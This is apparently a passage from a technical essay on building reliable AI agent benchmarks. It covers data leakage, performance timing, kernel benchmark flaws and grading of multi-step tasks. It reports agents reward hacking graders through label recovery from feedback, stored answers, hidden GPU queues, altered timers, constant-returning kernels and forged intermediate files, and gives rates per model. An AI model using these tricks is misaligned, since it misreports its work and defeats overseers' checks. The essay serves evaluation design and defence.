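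A short seed can be found by brute force. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a program testing a million per second can try in 72 minutes. A 128-bit seed has too many values to search, provided the generator uses all 128 bits. GPT-6.1 Sol tried to find private seeds by brute force in *OWE-Bench* and failed. However, even a long seed doesn't hide regular patterns in the test cases. If the generator always puts the fault in the last third of the log, an agent can learn this from the development cases.

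**Feedback.** *EdgeBench* reports that, during its development, agents reconstructed hidden targets from the judge's feedback. This can be easy. If the judge reports the absolute error for every case, submitting 0 for each one reveals the size of its target, and a second submission reveals the sign. An agent that sees only overall accuracy can still recover 100 yes-or-no labels in about 100 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls.

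Plain pass-or-fail verdicts leak much less. Ten verdicts can form at most 1,024 sequences. If every faulty program fixed in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of passing by luck, an agent that has seen ten verdicts can raise that chance to at most about one in 1,000, by an argument from Dwork and colleagues.

| Leak | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published material | New instances, and no network access or only a web snapshot from before the release | Outsiders cannot inspect the new instances, which may also differ in difficulty |
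| Metadata | Shuffle rows, renumber records and reset timestamps | The data are less realistic and harder to trace to their source |
| Predictable generator | Several long private seeds, and varied settings | Nobody else can regenerate the hidden data |
| Feedback | None, or rounded totals on separate cases with a limit on submissions | Agents and developers learn less about why work failed |
| Long use | Retire cases and replace them | Old and new scores are not directly comparable |

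Benchmarks differ in how much they keep secret. *EdgeBench* released 51 of its 134 tasks, so outsiders cannot check the other 83. *OWE-Bench* released all its tasks and trajectories. Each of its files contains a canary string, a unique marker that lets AI developers filter the file out of training data, and agents may search only a web snapshot from before the release. Neither protection is complete. The canary string works only if developers filter for it, and in 3 of 300 test searches for research papers, the snapshot service returned content that was too recent or had no clear date.

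When a benchmark generates its own data, a reasonable compromise between openness and secrecy is to publish the generator, some sample instances with their seeds, and a checksum of the private seed and hidden files. After retiring the hidden cases, the author releases the private seed and files too. Anyone can then regenerate the data, rerun the grader, and use the checksum to confirm that nobody changed the cases. Developers could still train on unlimited instances from the published generator. Authors can reduce this risk by taking some hidden cases from real logs or from a second, private generator.

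To decide when to retire a set, the author can run a few older and newer models on both the old cases and fresh ones. If all the models score lower on the fresh cases by a similar amount, those cases are probably just harder. If the newer models' scores drop much more than the older models' scores, the old set has probably leaked into the newer models' training data. The author can also use these runs to relate old scores to new ones. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the search for leaks whenever the tasks, agents, harness or scoring change, since a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

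## Scoring optimisation tasks by measured performance

The correct output is the same on every machine, so a grader can compare a program's output with a stored answer. Running time, however, depends on the processor, the temperature of the machine, the library versions and whatever else is running. Memory use also varies, though usually less, and the cost of running a program is often its running time multiplied by a price. To score any of these, the grader has to take a measurement while the program runs, and that measurement will have some error.

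Thaman's basic rule for performance tasks is that only performance measured by the grader counts. The seven models that reward hacked most often overall each did so most often in this task family. In one run, the agent reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed-up without making the code much faster.

### Taking the measurement

A sound procedure has seven steps.

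1. Run the program on hidden inputs and check its outputs. If they are wrong, the program gets no credit for speed.
2. Move the program to a fixed machine that runs nothing else, with fixed library versions and, where possible, a fixed clock speed.
3. Do a few warm-up runs and discard their times. First runs are often slow because the machine is still compiling code and loading data.
4. Time the program with a clock that the submitted code cannot change, and stop the clock only when all the work has finished.
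5. Use fresh inputs for every timed run, and check those outputs too. Otherwise a program can store its answers during the correctness test and return them when the clock is running.
6. Alternate runs of the submission with runs of the baseline, the program whose speed it has to beat.
7. Measure memory in a separate run, under a hard limit.

Alternating baseline and submission runs matters because machine speed drifts. Suppose a machine heats up and slows steadily by 4% over 20 runs. If the grader runs the baseline ten times and then the submission ten times, the submission will look 2% slower than it is. Alternating the two reduces this error to about 0.2%.

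*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) follows much of this procedure. This benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA has 235 problems in which the goal is to write faster kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The harness locks the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz, does ten warm-up runs and then 50 timed ones, and repeats this three times. Before each timed run, it clears the cache by overwriting 256 MB of memory and copies the inputs to new addresses. It does not alternate these runs with runs of the baseline, which makes the locked clock more important.

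The baseline's speed also changes with the versions of its libraries. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its kernels with those in an older archive, whose makers used earlier versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch and of NVIDIA's software. It warns that the versions affect which routines PyTorch uses and how fast they run. A task author who updates the software should therefore time the baseline again.

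*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures memory by resetting PyTorch's counter, running the kernel once and reading the peak. Of the correct kernels by GPT-5.5, the best model tested, 28% used more memory than the baseline, which a score for speed alone would have missed. The counter covers only memory that PyTorch allocates, so it misses any that a kernel gets directly from the driver. Thaman's memory step instead requires the program to complete a hidden workload under a hard memory cap. Graders should measure memory and speed in separate runs because tracking memory can slow the program down, as *SWE-Opt* (2026) notes of Python's standard memory tracer.

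### How small a speed-up the grader can establish

Suppose the running times of both programs vary by 5% from run to run, and the grader runs each program ten times. Each average then has a standard error of

5% / √10 ≈ 1.6%

and the ratio of the two averages has a standard error of

√(1.6² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.2%

A measured speed-up of 3% has a 95% interval from about −1.4% to 7.4%, so the submission may not be faster at all. The grader would need about 44 runs of each program to have an 80% chance of detecting a true speed-up of 3%. Ten runs are plenty to detect a speed-up of 10%.

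This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If one machine favours the submission by 3%, repeating the test on that machine will give a more precise estimate with the same 3% bias. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) tested how much the choice of machine matters in three benchmarks in which agents try to speed up real software projects. Each task has a reference patch meant to make the software faster. The researchers replayed these patches on several machines and counted how many met the benchmark's own validity rules every time.

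| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference patch valid in every replay |
|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 39 (38%) |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 11 (8%) |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 411 (83%) |

SWE-Perf did worst because many of its reference patches hardly change the running time. A patch identical to the reference could pass on one machine and fail on another.

Small inputs cause a similar problem in benchmarks of algorithm speed. In AlgoTune, as *RL4RLA* (2026) describes it, an agent repeatedly rewrites a reference program to make it faster, and a held-out test set checks that the outputs stay correct. Held-out tests don't ensure that the inputs are large enough to reveal a difference in speed. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, examined four other benchmarks, made up of short Python functions. Each of the 1,538 tasks has a standard solution and a supposedly faster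 one. Two of the benchmarks had timed each program only once.

Le and colleagues ran both solutions in each of 1,538 pairs 30 times and found that the supposedly faster one was significantly faster in only 94 pairs (6.11%). Some of those results may be due to chance, since a test at the 5% level would produce dozens of them even if the programs in every pair were equally fast. They then read 308 of the other pairs. In 99, the "faster" solution contained no meaningful improvement; one only reordered some conditions. The other 209 had changes that should have improved speed, but the test inputs were too small or too easy to show it. When language models wrote more demanding tests, about a quarter of 1,345 previously indistinguishable pairs showed a significant difference.

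An author can apply the same check before release by timing the reference solution against the baseline. If the grader can't reliably distinguish the two, it can't reward an agent for finding the same improvement.

### What went wrong in kernel benchmarks

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that wrote kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that the kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's, and reports that some of them turned out to be bogus. Outsiders had failed to reproduce the speed-ups. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its system had sometimes skipped the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the grader.

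Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update of the benchmark Sakana AI had used, describes evaluation code that read a kernel's output from the same memory where the reference program had left its result. A kernel that did nothing therefore appeared correct. A grader can prevent this by overwriting the output memory with invalid values before each run.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI later evaluated their newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Its average speed-up fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times once they excluded tasks with exploitable faults. Some cheating kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster. Their replacement benchmark varies the inputs and starting values and times each kernel in several ways.

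Some of the tasks themselves were flawed. Many KernelBench problems ran for only microseconds, so starting the kernel could take up most of the measured time. If starting takes 10 microseconds and a better kernel cuts the work from 3 microseconds to 1, the total falls from 13 microseconds to 11. The measured speed-up is 1.18, although the kernel is three times faster. The Stanford lab enlarged such problems until they ran for 1 to 15 milliseconds, with one going from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Other tasks had the same output for every input, so the fastest correct program just returned a constant. METR's quality filters removed 43 tasks for this and related reasons.

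A kernel can also exploit the test values. KernelBench tested kernels on numbers between 0 and 1. One task asks for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the dimensions of the test input and returned that input unchanged, for an apparent 374-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues now also test each kernel on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They don't vary the dimensions, because tuning a kernel to a known size is legitimate. Varying them also wouldn't have exposed this kernel, which computed ReLU correctly for every other size.

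The largest correction was to the baseline. PyTorch can multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision if one setting is turned on, but the standard KernelBench baseline left it off. With the setting on and the additional tests included, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On problems that combine several operations, the new baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the additional tests then lowered it only to 0.85. These results don't show that GPT-5.5 can't write fast kernels, since it reached 1.63 on the same problems at a lower precision where PyTorch uses fast matrix multiplication by default. The models also had no chance to test and revise their kernels.

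The timing measurement is the other weak point. While building *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin and colleagues had agents optimise every problem, and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking. The main tricks and fixes were as follows.

| Trick | How it works | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden work | The kernel runs in a queue that the clock does not cover | Wait for all queues to finish, or forbid extra ones |
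| Stored answers | The program computes once, then returns a copy | Change the inputs and their addresses for each run |
| Delayed work | The program returns an object that computes its values only when the grader compares them | Accept only finished outputs |
| Altered clock | The program replaces the timing function | Check the function before and after the run |
| Lower precision | The program computes with fewer digits and converts the result back | Use tighter tolerances |

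Forbidding extra queues also rules out some legitimate optimisations. Lin and colleagues accept this loss because large kernels gain little from them. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead runs each kernel inside a complete AI framework and times it from a separate process. *CANN Bench* (2026) rejects any run after which the benchmark's timing functions can no longer be trusted.

A grader can catch some of the remaining errors by calculating the minimum time the hardware needs. In the Stanford lab's example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the required precision, so a kernel that performs all of them needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. A faster time is a reason to inspect the kernel, but it does not prove cheating, because a program can legitimately skip operations if the inputs have structure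 it can use.

Most of these repairs followed the discovery of a particular trick. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) criticises earlier work for exploiting or patching the correctness checks without measuring how good they were. It uses mutation analysis, which means planting known faults in working code and counting how many the check catches. That seems the better test of a repair, since a grader that blocks every known trick may still accept kernels with ordinary bugs.

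### Pass marks and continuous scores

A task author can turn a measured speed-up into a pass or fail, as Thaman does for the optimisation step, or into a score that rises with the speed-up. A pass mark makes sense when users have a real requirement, such as a nightly job that must finish within an hour, and it makes results easy to report.

Noise can determine whether a program near the pass mark passes. With a standard error of 2.2%, a program exactly at the mark passes half the time, and one that is 2% better still fails almost one time in five. The task author should therefore put the mark in a wide gap between good and poor solutions. If the obvious fix makes a program 1.5 times faster and the reference solution makes it four times faster, a mark at 2.5 times is far enough from both that noise won't change either result. But an agent that makes the program 2.6 times faster then gets the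 same credit as one that makes it 10 times faster.

Continuous scores keep this information. *PerfAgent* (2026) explains that GSO and SWE-fficiency divide the agent's speed-up by a human expert's. If the agent makes the software three times faster and the expert makes it four times faster, the ratio is 0.75.

The benchmark still has to combine the ratios into one score, and the choice of average can change that score substantially. For two tasks with ratios of 1.0 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.55, the geometric mean 0.32 and the harmonic mean 0.18. In the cross-machine audit, eight submissions appeared on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and the official rankings disagreed on 9 of the 28 pairs. The scoring rule may not explain every disagreement, because the two benchmarks also use different tasks. Still, SWE-fficiency's rule makes its ranking fragile, since the ten worst tasks out of 498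 carried 58.5 to 82.8% of the weight in a submission's score.

As a compromise, KernelBench's original measure gives the share of problems for which the kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline, and the author can report it for several values of p. In the stricter evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of problems even though its average speed-up was 0.88. Both figures are needed to show that the model won on many problems but that its losses were large enough to pull the average below 1.

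A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring failed tasks. Zhang and colleagues average speed-ups only over the problems that a model solved, so a model could raise its average by failing problems where its speed-up would have been small. Lin and colleagues avoid this by giving incorrect kernels a score of zero and averaging over all problems.

### Normalised scores and their ceilings

*OWE-Bench* has no pass marks. Each task gives a reward r, and the benchmark converts it into a normalised score

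max(0, min(1, (r − b)/(c − b)))

where b is the reward of the starting solution and c is the ceiling, an estimate of what current technology can achieve. In the aircraft task, b is 0.227 and c is 1. In one experiment, full-length runs earned an average reward of 0.630, which corresponds to

(0.630 − 0.227)/(1 − 0.227) ≈ 0.52

or 52%. A reward of 0.15 would give −0.10, which the formula raises to 0. An agent that makes the design slightly worse therefore gets the same score as one that delivers nothing.

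The formula also magnifies noise when the baseline and ceiling are close together. Suppose r is the speed-up, with a standard error of 0.022. If the best possible speed-up is 1.02, the range from baseline to ceiling is only 0.02, so the error is larger than the whole range. If the best possible speed-up is 3, the same error is about one point out of 100.

Estimating the ceiling takes the most judgment. *OWE-Bench* uses five kinds:

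| Basis of the ceiling | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | Every chess puzzle solved |
| Engineering bound | 6 | 95% of the way to the estimated limit of a GPU kernel |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | Buildings 0.37% cheaper than the best known designs |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | A graphics program that needs 6.64 times fewer instructions |
| Target set by the authors | 2 | The points cap in the aircraft task |

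Even the engineering bounds include estimates. The limit for one set of chemistry kernels assumes that they can reach 35% of the processor's theoretical peak. For the graphics program, the underlying model gave ceilings on the reduction in instructions from 3.7-fold to 8.3-fold. If the score rose linearly with the reduction, a program that needed a third of the original instructions would score 74% with the lowest ceiling and 27% with the highest.

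The path from baseline to ceiling differs as well. Five tasks use a logarithmic reward,

r = ln(1/(1 − p)) / ln 20

where p is the share of the gap to the estimated limit that the agent has closed. Closing half the gap earns 0.23, and closing 95% earns 1. On a task with a straight-line reward, going halfway earns 0.50. So a score of 50% can mean half the possible saving on one task and much more than half on another. *OWE-Bench* itself says that its scores compare the remaining room for improvement only roughly. Comparing two agents on the same task is much safer, because both face the same baseline and ceiling. When the author averages over tasks, though, the ceilings still determine how much each gain counts, so the raw measurements should be public too.

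*SOL-ExecBench* takes its upper anchor from the hardware. Its program estimates the shortest possible running time T₀ from the number of operations and the amount of data a kernel must move. With T for the kernel's time and T_b for the baseline's, the score is

S = (T_b − T₀) / ((T − T₀) + (T_b − T₀))

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 50/(25 + 50), or 0.67. Across all the problems, speed-up over plain PyTorch had almost no correlation with distance from the limit (0.10). A kernel can be ten times faster than PyTorch and still more than ten times slower than the hardware allows. NVIDIA keeps the scoring baseline private and may replace it with a faster one, which would lower the scores of unchanged kernels.

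### Alternatives to the clock

Some quantities related to speed don't vary from run to run, or vary much less.

| Measure | Advantage | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction count | Other programs on the machine hardly affect it | Waiting for memory or disk, and the different speeds of instructions |
| Simulated hardware | The same program can give the same result anywhere | Whatever the simulator does not model |
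| Exact objective, such as file length | The grader can calculate it without timing anything | Whether the improvement makes any difference in use |

*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) counts processor instructions to avoid noise from the operating system, and takes the logarithm of the counts so that a few very large ones don't dominate. Two *OWE-Bench* tasks count instructions on a simulated processor of the kind found in small devices. The count is a reasonable guide to speed on a simple processor that runs one program at a time, but it can be misleading on a modern computer. For example, summing a large table row by row or column by column takes about the same number of instructions, but one order can be several times slower because the processor keeps waiting for data.

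Exact objectives are less realistic in another way. One *OWE-Bench* task scores how many pages of memory a program touches when it starts, and another scores the length of a script that reproduces a series of database changes. Touching fewer pages should help a program start faster, but the score doesn't measure how much faster, and the shortest script may be slow to run. An objective that looks exact can also be noisy. The concrete-building task scores the cost of a design, but grading alone gives differences between its scores a standard deviation of 0.045. Grading the same file several times would reveal this noise before release.

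An instruction count or exact objective is usually a better measure than running time when the grader must run on many different machines, or when the improvements are too small for a clock to detect. If the task is meant to produce faster software, the author should also time a sample of the best submissions on real hardware to check that programs with better scores run faster.

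## Checking intermediate files in multi-step tasks

A grader that checks only the end of a six-step task gives a zero both to an agent that misread the timestamps at step 1 and to one whose script had a bug at step 6. If the grader also recomputes the intermediate files, it can show which step went wrong first and give credit for the correct steps. It can also catch an agent that skipped work, for instance by writing a plausible list of request IDs without searching the log. However, the task author has to maintain more grading code, and each additional check might fail a correct solution.

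### How a chain ties each file to its inputs

Thaman runs the steps of each task family in two ways. In the independent version, each step is a separate task. In the chained version, the agent has to complete two to seven steps in order, and later steps need the files from earlier ones.

1. The agent finds the anomalous time window in a service log and writes it to `window.json`. The grader finds the window itself and accepts a small difference.
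2. The agent extracts the trace IDs of the requests that meet certain constraints. The grader compares the list with its own and checks that the IDs fall inside the window from step 1.
3. The agent looks up the payload of each request in several shards and joins it to the trace ID. The grader checks that every ID from step 2 appears with one correct record.

An agent could easily invent IDs in the right format. But the IDs must also belong to real requests from the right few minutes, and the payloads must match the shards. An agent is unlikely to meet all of these conditions without reading the files.

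The tolerances of linked steps must be compatible. Suppose the true window starts at 14:00:00 and the grader accepts errors of up to five seconds. An agent that reports 14:00:04 passes step 1, but it can't pass step 2 if a required request arrived at 14:00:02. Listing that request would include an ID from outside the agent's window, and omitting it would leave out a required ID. The task author can avoid this by requiring only requests that lie at least five seconds inside the true window and treating those near the edges as optional.

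Thaman's harness also enforces the dependencies with hashes, which are checksums designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same value. The grader recomputes the upstream file from the task's inputs and compares its hash with the hash of the agent's file. A forged file may have the right columns and plausible values, but its hash will differ. The grader must compute the expected hash itself, because an agent that only had to record the hash of `window.json` in its next file could hash an invented window.

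Hashes help less with small outputs. A root cause consists of one field and one value, and the same cause may come up in many instances, so a file copied from another instance could match. One defence in Thaman's hardening experiment is a nonce, a random value unique to the instance, which the harness embeds and the intermediate files must preserve. A file copied from another instance would have the wrong nonce, but an agent that has read the right one can write it into an invented file. A stricter defence checks that the agent produced the file with a specified kind of command, or that the file contains a token the agent can't forge. A tool outside the sandbox could create such a token by doing the lookup and signing its output with a secret key.

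Even a perfect match doesn't show how the agent obtained a file, as with the trace IDs that o3 copied. A mismatch can come from either an honest mistake or a forgery, and the only way to tell which is to check the log of the agent's commands.

### When an early step is wrong

Once an agent has made a mistake, the task author has to decide how to grade the later steps. The grader can check whether each later step follows from the correct upstream files or from the agent's own file. The author can also start a fresh run for each step with a correct input file.

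An invented log task shows how much the choice matters. The agent has to:

1. find the ten-minute window with the most failed requests
2. list the IDs of the failed requests in it
3. collect their payloads
4. name the field and value that caused the failures
5. write a script that repairs this value in new payloads
6. replay old requests through the script and report how many still fail

Of the three submissions, the "correct" one has no errors. In the "late window" submission, the agent picks a window ten minutes too late but does every later step correctly. A different fault was active in those ten minutes, so the agent names the wrong cause and repairs the wrong field. In the "invented files" submission, the agent finds the right window but guesses the cause from an error message. It then makes up IDs and payloads that fit the guess, writes a working script and reports the replay accurately.

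| Later steps graded against | Correct | Late window | Invented files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct upstream files | Passes all six | Passes none | Passes 1, 4, 5 and 6 |
| The agent's own files | Passes all six | Passes 2 to 6 | Passes 1, 4, 5 and 6 |
| Fresh runs from correct files | Passes all six | Passes 2 to 6 | Passes 1, 4, 5 and 6 |

The last row assumes that each agent would behave as it did before, which the author can't know without running it.

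Grading against correct upstream files is the easiest method to build, because the author can store the expected output of every step. It also measures whether the files are right, which is what a user of them would want to know. But it counts one mistake six times, and it gives the agent that invented data credit for four more steps than the agent that misread a time.

Grading each step against the agent's own earlier files separates the first error from its consequences. This requires reference code that can run on whatever the agent delivers, including damaged files. An agent can also make later steps trivial by delivering an empty list of IDs, for which an empty list of payloads is correct. The task author should set minimum conditions for each upstream file and give no credit for later steps when the file fails them. Invented data are harder to deal with. In the example, step 4 passes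 because the agent made up payloads that support its guess.

Starting each step in a new run with the correct input file is the cleanest way to measure the skill at that step, and Thaman's independent version works this way. This takes six runs instead of one, and it doesn't test whether an agent can keep its own files in order over a long task. The run has to be new because an agent that received the correct file in the middle of a chain could compare it with its own file and discover its mistake.

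For most benchmarks, I would be wary of any rule that turns these step results directly into a headline score.

 

Thaman's default is simpler and safer because a chain passes only if every step passes, so the late window and the invented files both fail. The task author can then grade against the agent's own files to explain each failure, and check the log for signs that the agent invented files.

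Requiring every step makes long chains demanding. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes all six with probability

0.95^6 ≈ 0.735

or 73.5%. To complete 95% of chains, it would have to get each step right more than 99% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent. If they all occur in the same few runs, the agent completes 95% of chains, and if no two ever occur in the same run, it completes 70%. An agent in a chain may also notice an early error and go back to fix it. The author therefore has to measure the chain's pass rate and can't calculate it from separate step scores.

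The grader's mistakes also add up across checks. If each of six checks wrongly fails 1% of correct files, the grader wrongly fails about 6% of correct submissions.

### Partial credit and its baseline

With partial credit, a run gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each long command-line task into subtasks and calculate

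R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

where r_k is the score on subtask k, from 0 to 1, and w_k is its weight. The weights are equal by default, with more on the final goal where needed. An agent that passes five of six equally weighted steps and fails the last gets 0.83. If the last step has a weight of 5 and the others 1 each, it gets 0.50.

Some subtasks are pass or fail, such as checking whether a service responds. Others have a continuous score, which might fall steadily as a reproduced figure moves away from the correct value. In games and repeated audits, the score is an average over many episodes, so one lucky success has little effect. Most of the weight goes to hidden cases.

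Seventeen models attempted the benchmark's 46 tasks once each. Only 50 of the 782 runs reached the pass threshold of 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 (62.8%) fell in between, and a pass-or-fail grader would have given them the same score as runs that achieved nothing. Kimi K2.6 passed no task but had five runs between 0.75 and 0.95. Ranking the models by pass rate and by average score gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

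*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., October 2026) extended the benchmark to 77 tasks. Thirty of the new tasks are reconstruction tasks, where the agent has to write a program that behaves like an existing scientific or engineering tool.

1. The task's authors choose a working tool and the parameters to vary.
2. They run it on several scenarios, show the agent the inputs and outputs of six, and keep three hidden.
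3. The agent writes its program and can test it on the public scenarios.
4. The grader runs the program on the hidden scenarios, checks that it does not simply replay public outputs, and converts the evidence into a score on a six-stage ladder.

On these 30 tasks, the 15 models averaged 0.221 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 on the ladder. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 0.93 and scoring at least 0.95 on 24 tasks. Across all 77 tasks, it averaged 0.69 and passed 37.

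Li and colleagues take the gap between 0.221 and 0.653 as evidence that pass-or-fail scoring discards a lot of real progress. It does discard information, but the size of the gap depends on how easy the lower stages are, and the paper does not name the six stages. Suppose each of these stages earned a sixth of the credit: the program runs, its output has the right format, the output changes with the input, it matches the public scenarios, it matches one hidden scenario, and it matches all three. A program that always printed the first public output would get 0.33 for the first two stages without reconstructing anything.

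Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, measured this kind of baseline in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*. They built 3,000 reconstruction tasks from 500 programs and tried three ways of replaying public outputs. Returning one fixed output matched 34.3% of the fields in the hidden results. Returning the output of the most similar public scenario matched 38.0%, and picking the best public output with knowledge of the answers matched 44.3%. None of these methods passed any task under the strict rule, because the researchers kept only tasks on which all three failed.

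Failed runs by Qwen3.8-Max still had an average agreement of 75.4%. Yet of the roughly 2,100 programs that ran but failed, 1,591 gave the same output for every hidden scenario, so they did not reproduce how the output depends on the input. The researchers use partial agreement only for diagnosis. Benchmark authors who want to publish partial agreement should first score a few trivial submissions. If a fixed output scores 0.34 and an agent scores 0.75, the agent has closed 62% of the gap between the fixed output and a perfect score.

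Partial scores can also show when an agent gains or loses progress, which a single grade at the end can't show. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs its grader every 30 minutes during a three-hour attempt. The average score rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position.

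These measurements give the agent some feedback. When an agent claims to have finished, the harness checks the work and lets the agent continue if the work fails. In runs it never solved, MiniMax M3 made 58 such claims on average, and each failed check showed that its work was still wrong. To avoid giving this feedback, a task author can save a copy of the files at each checkpoint and grade the copies after the run.

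### When a required file fails correct work

Suppose an agent loads the log and all the payloads into a database, finds the root cause with one query, and writes a script that repairs every hidden payload. It never needed a list of trace IDs, so it didn't write `trace_ids.txt`, and the chain fails. The agent did break an instruction, because the specification asked for the file. But the failure is poor evidence about its ability to trace faults, which is what the author wanted to measure.

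Sediqin and colleagues sort a grader's checks by what they protect. The examples and treatments in the table apply their three types to the log task.

| Type | What it protects | Example | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The work the task asks for | The script repairs the hidden payloads | A failure fails the task |
| Process | A rule about the method | The agent runs the supplied replay tool | Report separately, unless users need the rule |
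| Administrative | The packaging | The report contains a field called `version` | Remove the check, or state the requirement clearly |

When several checks fail together, a critical failure takes precedence over a process failure, and a process failure over an administrative one. Otherwise, a wrong answer in a badly named file could look like a formatting error.

This scheme treats anything the prompt explicitly requires as critical, including a named output file, so the missing `trace_ids.txt` would be a critical failure. That is reasonable for auditing a finished benchmark, whose specification is fixed. An author who is still writing the task can ask whether anyone who received the diagnosis and the script would also need the file. If not, the file can still help locate errors when an agent delivers it, but its absence should not fail the task.

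Someone checking the diagnosis often needs to know which requests support it, so the author can ask for the list of IDs as evidence for the root cause. The agent with the database can produce the list with one more query, and the grader can check it regardless of the order in which the agent worked.

Sediqin and colleagues also looked for runs that had failed only on packaging, such as when an agent computes the right values but saves them in `result.csv` instead of the `results.csv` the grader expects. Their method can mark such a run as deserving better than its recorded zero if the prompt did not state the filename, the values match the reference, and the agent made no confirmed false claim. Across eight agent configurations on 97 professional tasks, no run qualified, because every candidate had wrong values. Packaging alone was evidently not a major cause of failure on that benchmark,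 though other graders may be much stricter about it.

A language model does the sorting. Its three votes were unanimous for 94.1% of 1,078 checks, and two separate passes agreed on 96.8%. The model is therefore consistent, but nobody has compared its labels with human ones. An author with six checks can label them by hand.

Some rules about procedure should affect the score. A customer-service agent that issues the right refund without the required authorisation leaves the database in the correct state, but a company would still object. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. They counted a success only if the agent also followed the policy, described the policy and data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the recorded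 successes failed at least one of these conditions, depending on the model and domain.

| Model | Recorded success, retail | Success with all rules met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% |

The stricter rule reverses the order of Mistral and Kimi. The importance of this reversal depends on what counts as a violation. Misquoting a fare rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does, which Cao and colleagues name as a limitation. They used GPT-5 as the judge, although it was also one of the three agents. They manually reviewed all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them, but this review could not show how many violations the judge had missed.

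They also found tasks whose definitions left out legitimate alternative actions, so a reasonable agent could fail for taking one of them. This is the same problem as the missing ID list. A grader should therefore fail an agent for breaking a procedural rule only if the specification states the rule and the user would reject a correct outcome reached by breaking it.

### Reward hacking in longer and harder chains

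Intermediate files also give agents more to fake. In Thaman's chained tasks, the most common kind of reward hacking was sequence manipulation, such as forging an intermediate file to avoid resource-intensive earlier steps. It made up 31% of all reward hacking in the benchmark.

Reward hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. The increase was steeper for models trained mainly with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The average rate at five steps was 8.1%, but it was only 2.3% for chains of five much simpler tasks, such as comparing version numbers and validating a file, so the number of steps alone can't explain the rate.

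Some increase in reward hacking is expected in longer tasks, because each step gives the agent another opportunity. If the chance were the same at every step, a rate of 8.1% in five-step tasks would imply about 1.7% in one-step tasks, 6.5% in four-step tasks and 11.2% in seven-step tasks. That would be a smooth rise, whereas the observed rate jumps at five steps and then levels off.

Thaman attributes the jump to the content of step 5, the first step that the agent can't check for itself. A shortcut may become more attractive when the agent can't confirm that honest work has succeeded. The jump appears in all four task families, which fits this account.

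The performance family does not fit this explanation well. Its third step already uses hidden functional tests and its fourth uses hidden adversarial inputs, so the jump should arguably come earlier there. Step 5 in that family adds a memory limit, which the agent can test on its own workload much as it can test its faster program at step 3. Length and content also change together, because only longer chains reach step 5. An experiment could separate their effects by moving a step with hidden data to the start of a chain, or by building five-step chains in which the agent can fully check every step.

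The samples are small, so the overall rise is more credible than its exact shape. Each model attempted five chains of each length, or 35 in total. A model that never reward hacked in its five chains of one length could still have a true rate of up to 45%. All 13 models together attempted 65 chains per length. Five cases of reward hacking in 65 chains would be 7.7%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 17%, and six would be 9.2%. The published 8.1% lies between these two values, so it probably counts something other than whole chains.

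The evidence on difficulty is somewhat stronger because reward hacking increased for all 13 models when Thaman made the honest work longer in the harder variants.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
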